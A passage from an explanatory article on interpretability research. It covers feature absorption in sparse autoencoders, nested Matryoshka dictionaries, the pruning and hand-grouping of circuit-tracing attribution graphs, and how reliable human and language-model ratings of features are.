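They are less worried about ordinary splitting than about absorption. One autoencoder had separate features for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l, and both were easy to identify. With absorption, the label "starts with S" looks correct, but a reader who relies on it would wrongly predict that the feature activates on "short". An explanation of how the model spells "short" would also omit this feature, which is the one a reader would most expect to see.

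### Coarse and fine features in one dictionary

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, learn broad and narrow features together. Bussmann and colleagues trained one on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 features in a fixed order. The first 2,048 features had to rebuild the activations on their own, and so did the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. Leaving aside a small extra term, training minimises

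Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the version rebuilt from the first m features.

Suppose the feature "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and the feature for "short" comes later. That first group has no other feature to represent that "short" starts with S, so "starts with S" has to stay active on that word. If both features were in the first group, nesting would not prevent absorption.

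The table compares this design with a standard autoencoder when an average of 40 features are active on each token.

| | Matryoshka | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed to detect one first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variation in the activations explained | 70% | 72% |

The nested design greatly reduced absorption and rebuilt the activations only slightly less accurately, though training took about 50% longer. Its performance held steady or improved on almost all measures as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while other designs often got worse.

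The first two rows concern only the first letters of words, which are easy to check but aren't what most readers want explained. Female words are closer to an ordinary concept. In a standard dictionary of 1,000 features from a model trained on children's stories, the feature for female words no longer responded to "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own features. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features also had features for the names but kept the general feature intact.

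*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested dictionaries may not learn the same useful features each time they are trained, so labels for one dictionary may not apply to the next. The first group also contains the features that best reconstruct the activations, which may not match the basic level at which people usually name things.

### Pruning a graph of features

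A list of active features doesn't show how the model gets from a prompt to its answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) presents graphs of this process. The researchers built them with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder whose features approximate the model's calculations instead of reconstructing its activations.

The nodes of a graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and error nodes for what the features don't capture. The edges show how much each node contributes to another. With about a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

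The researchers therefore prune each graph. They calculate how much each node influences the output through all paths, and keep the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total influence. They then remove weak edges in a similar way. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and they estimate that it reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%. The table shows how the results for one prompt, which asked for an acronym, depend on the share of influence kept.

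| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness here is the share of the input to important nodes that the remaining features account for. Unlike the completeness score for bottleneck models, it isn't based on accuracy, so a score of 0.70 does not mean the graph gives the right output 70% of the time.

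Removing the first 99 nodes lowers completeness by 0.04, while removing the last 28 lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. A designer can therefore shorten a very large graph with little loss of completeness, but the loss per node rises quickly once only a few dozen nodes remain. Many pruned graphs are much larger than this one, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which the researchers consider too much to interpret at once.

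### Merging features by hand

To simplify the graphs further, Ameisen and colleagues merged related features into groups they call supernodes. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each for different contexts or capitalisations of the word. Only the word's first letter matters for this acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one. A prompt about capitalisation might require keeping them separate. The right grouping depends on the question, so no single dictionary size will suit every explanation.

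In another test, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A feature that meant "say 'during'" would be active on all twelve, but every feature they found was active on only some of them. Features also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. A smaller transcoder might have more general features, but it would capture less of what the model does.

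The researchers acknowledge that grouping features by hand takes a lot of work and probably loses information. They chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams explain, because the diagrams deliberately leave out necessary but uninteresting steps. The completeness figures therefore describe the pruned graphs, and the much simpler diagrams that most readers see could explain considerably less.

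The researchers tested whether the groups they showed had the expected effects. For example, suppressing the "Digital" or "Analytics" group weakened the group that leads the model to output "DA". This is good evidence for those links, but it can't show how much the diagram omits.

Two papers from 2026 automate the grouping of features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups features by how they respond to a small set of test prompts. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* has a language model read descriptions of the features and sort them into groups. On questions about capitals that require an intermediate step, the resulting groups included one for that step in 97 of 100 prompts. The groups scored as well as human-made ones on automated measures of interpretability, but these measures don't show whether readers understand the resulting diagrams equally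 well.

### What people and language models have rated

Human raters in this research did not compare dictionaries of different sizes. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one of the researchers scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and scores above 8 seemed "quite interpretable". This result supports using features instead of neurons, but it comes from one expert and doesn't show whether 4,096 features are easier to understand than 512.

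The comparisons by size use language models to measure interpretability. In the circuit-tracing work, two such measures improved as the transcoder grew, but the researchers also trained the larger transcoders for longer. Bussmann and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to describe 1,000 features and predict when each would be active. Matryoshka features scored about as well as standard ones. The team left testing how well people can interpret the features to future work.

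These scores could easily favour fine dictionaries for reasons that don't help a reader. Each of the three base64 features might score highly, but the scores don't measure the effort of understanding all three and how they fit together. Tests like this can also miss absorption. If a feature for words starting with S fails on one such word in a hundred, a test with ten randomly chosen S-words has about a 10% chance of including an exception.

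In their circuit-tracing work, Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automated ones, but they made many labelling mistakes themselves. They discovered these mistakes when studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, because they could check each feature on all 10,000 possible sums. They had thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Someone relying on the first label would wrongly expect the feature to be active for 7 + 8. Most features can't be checked on every possible case, and the researchers expect labelling to be much harder for, say, dozens of slightly different features involved in refusing a request.
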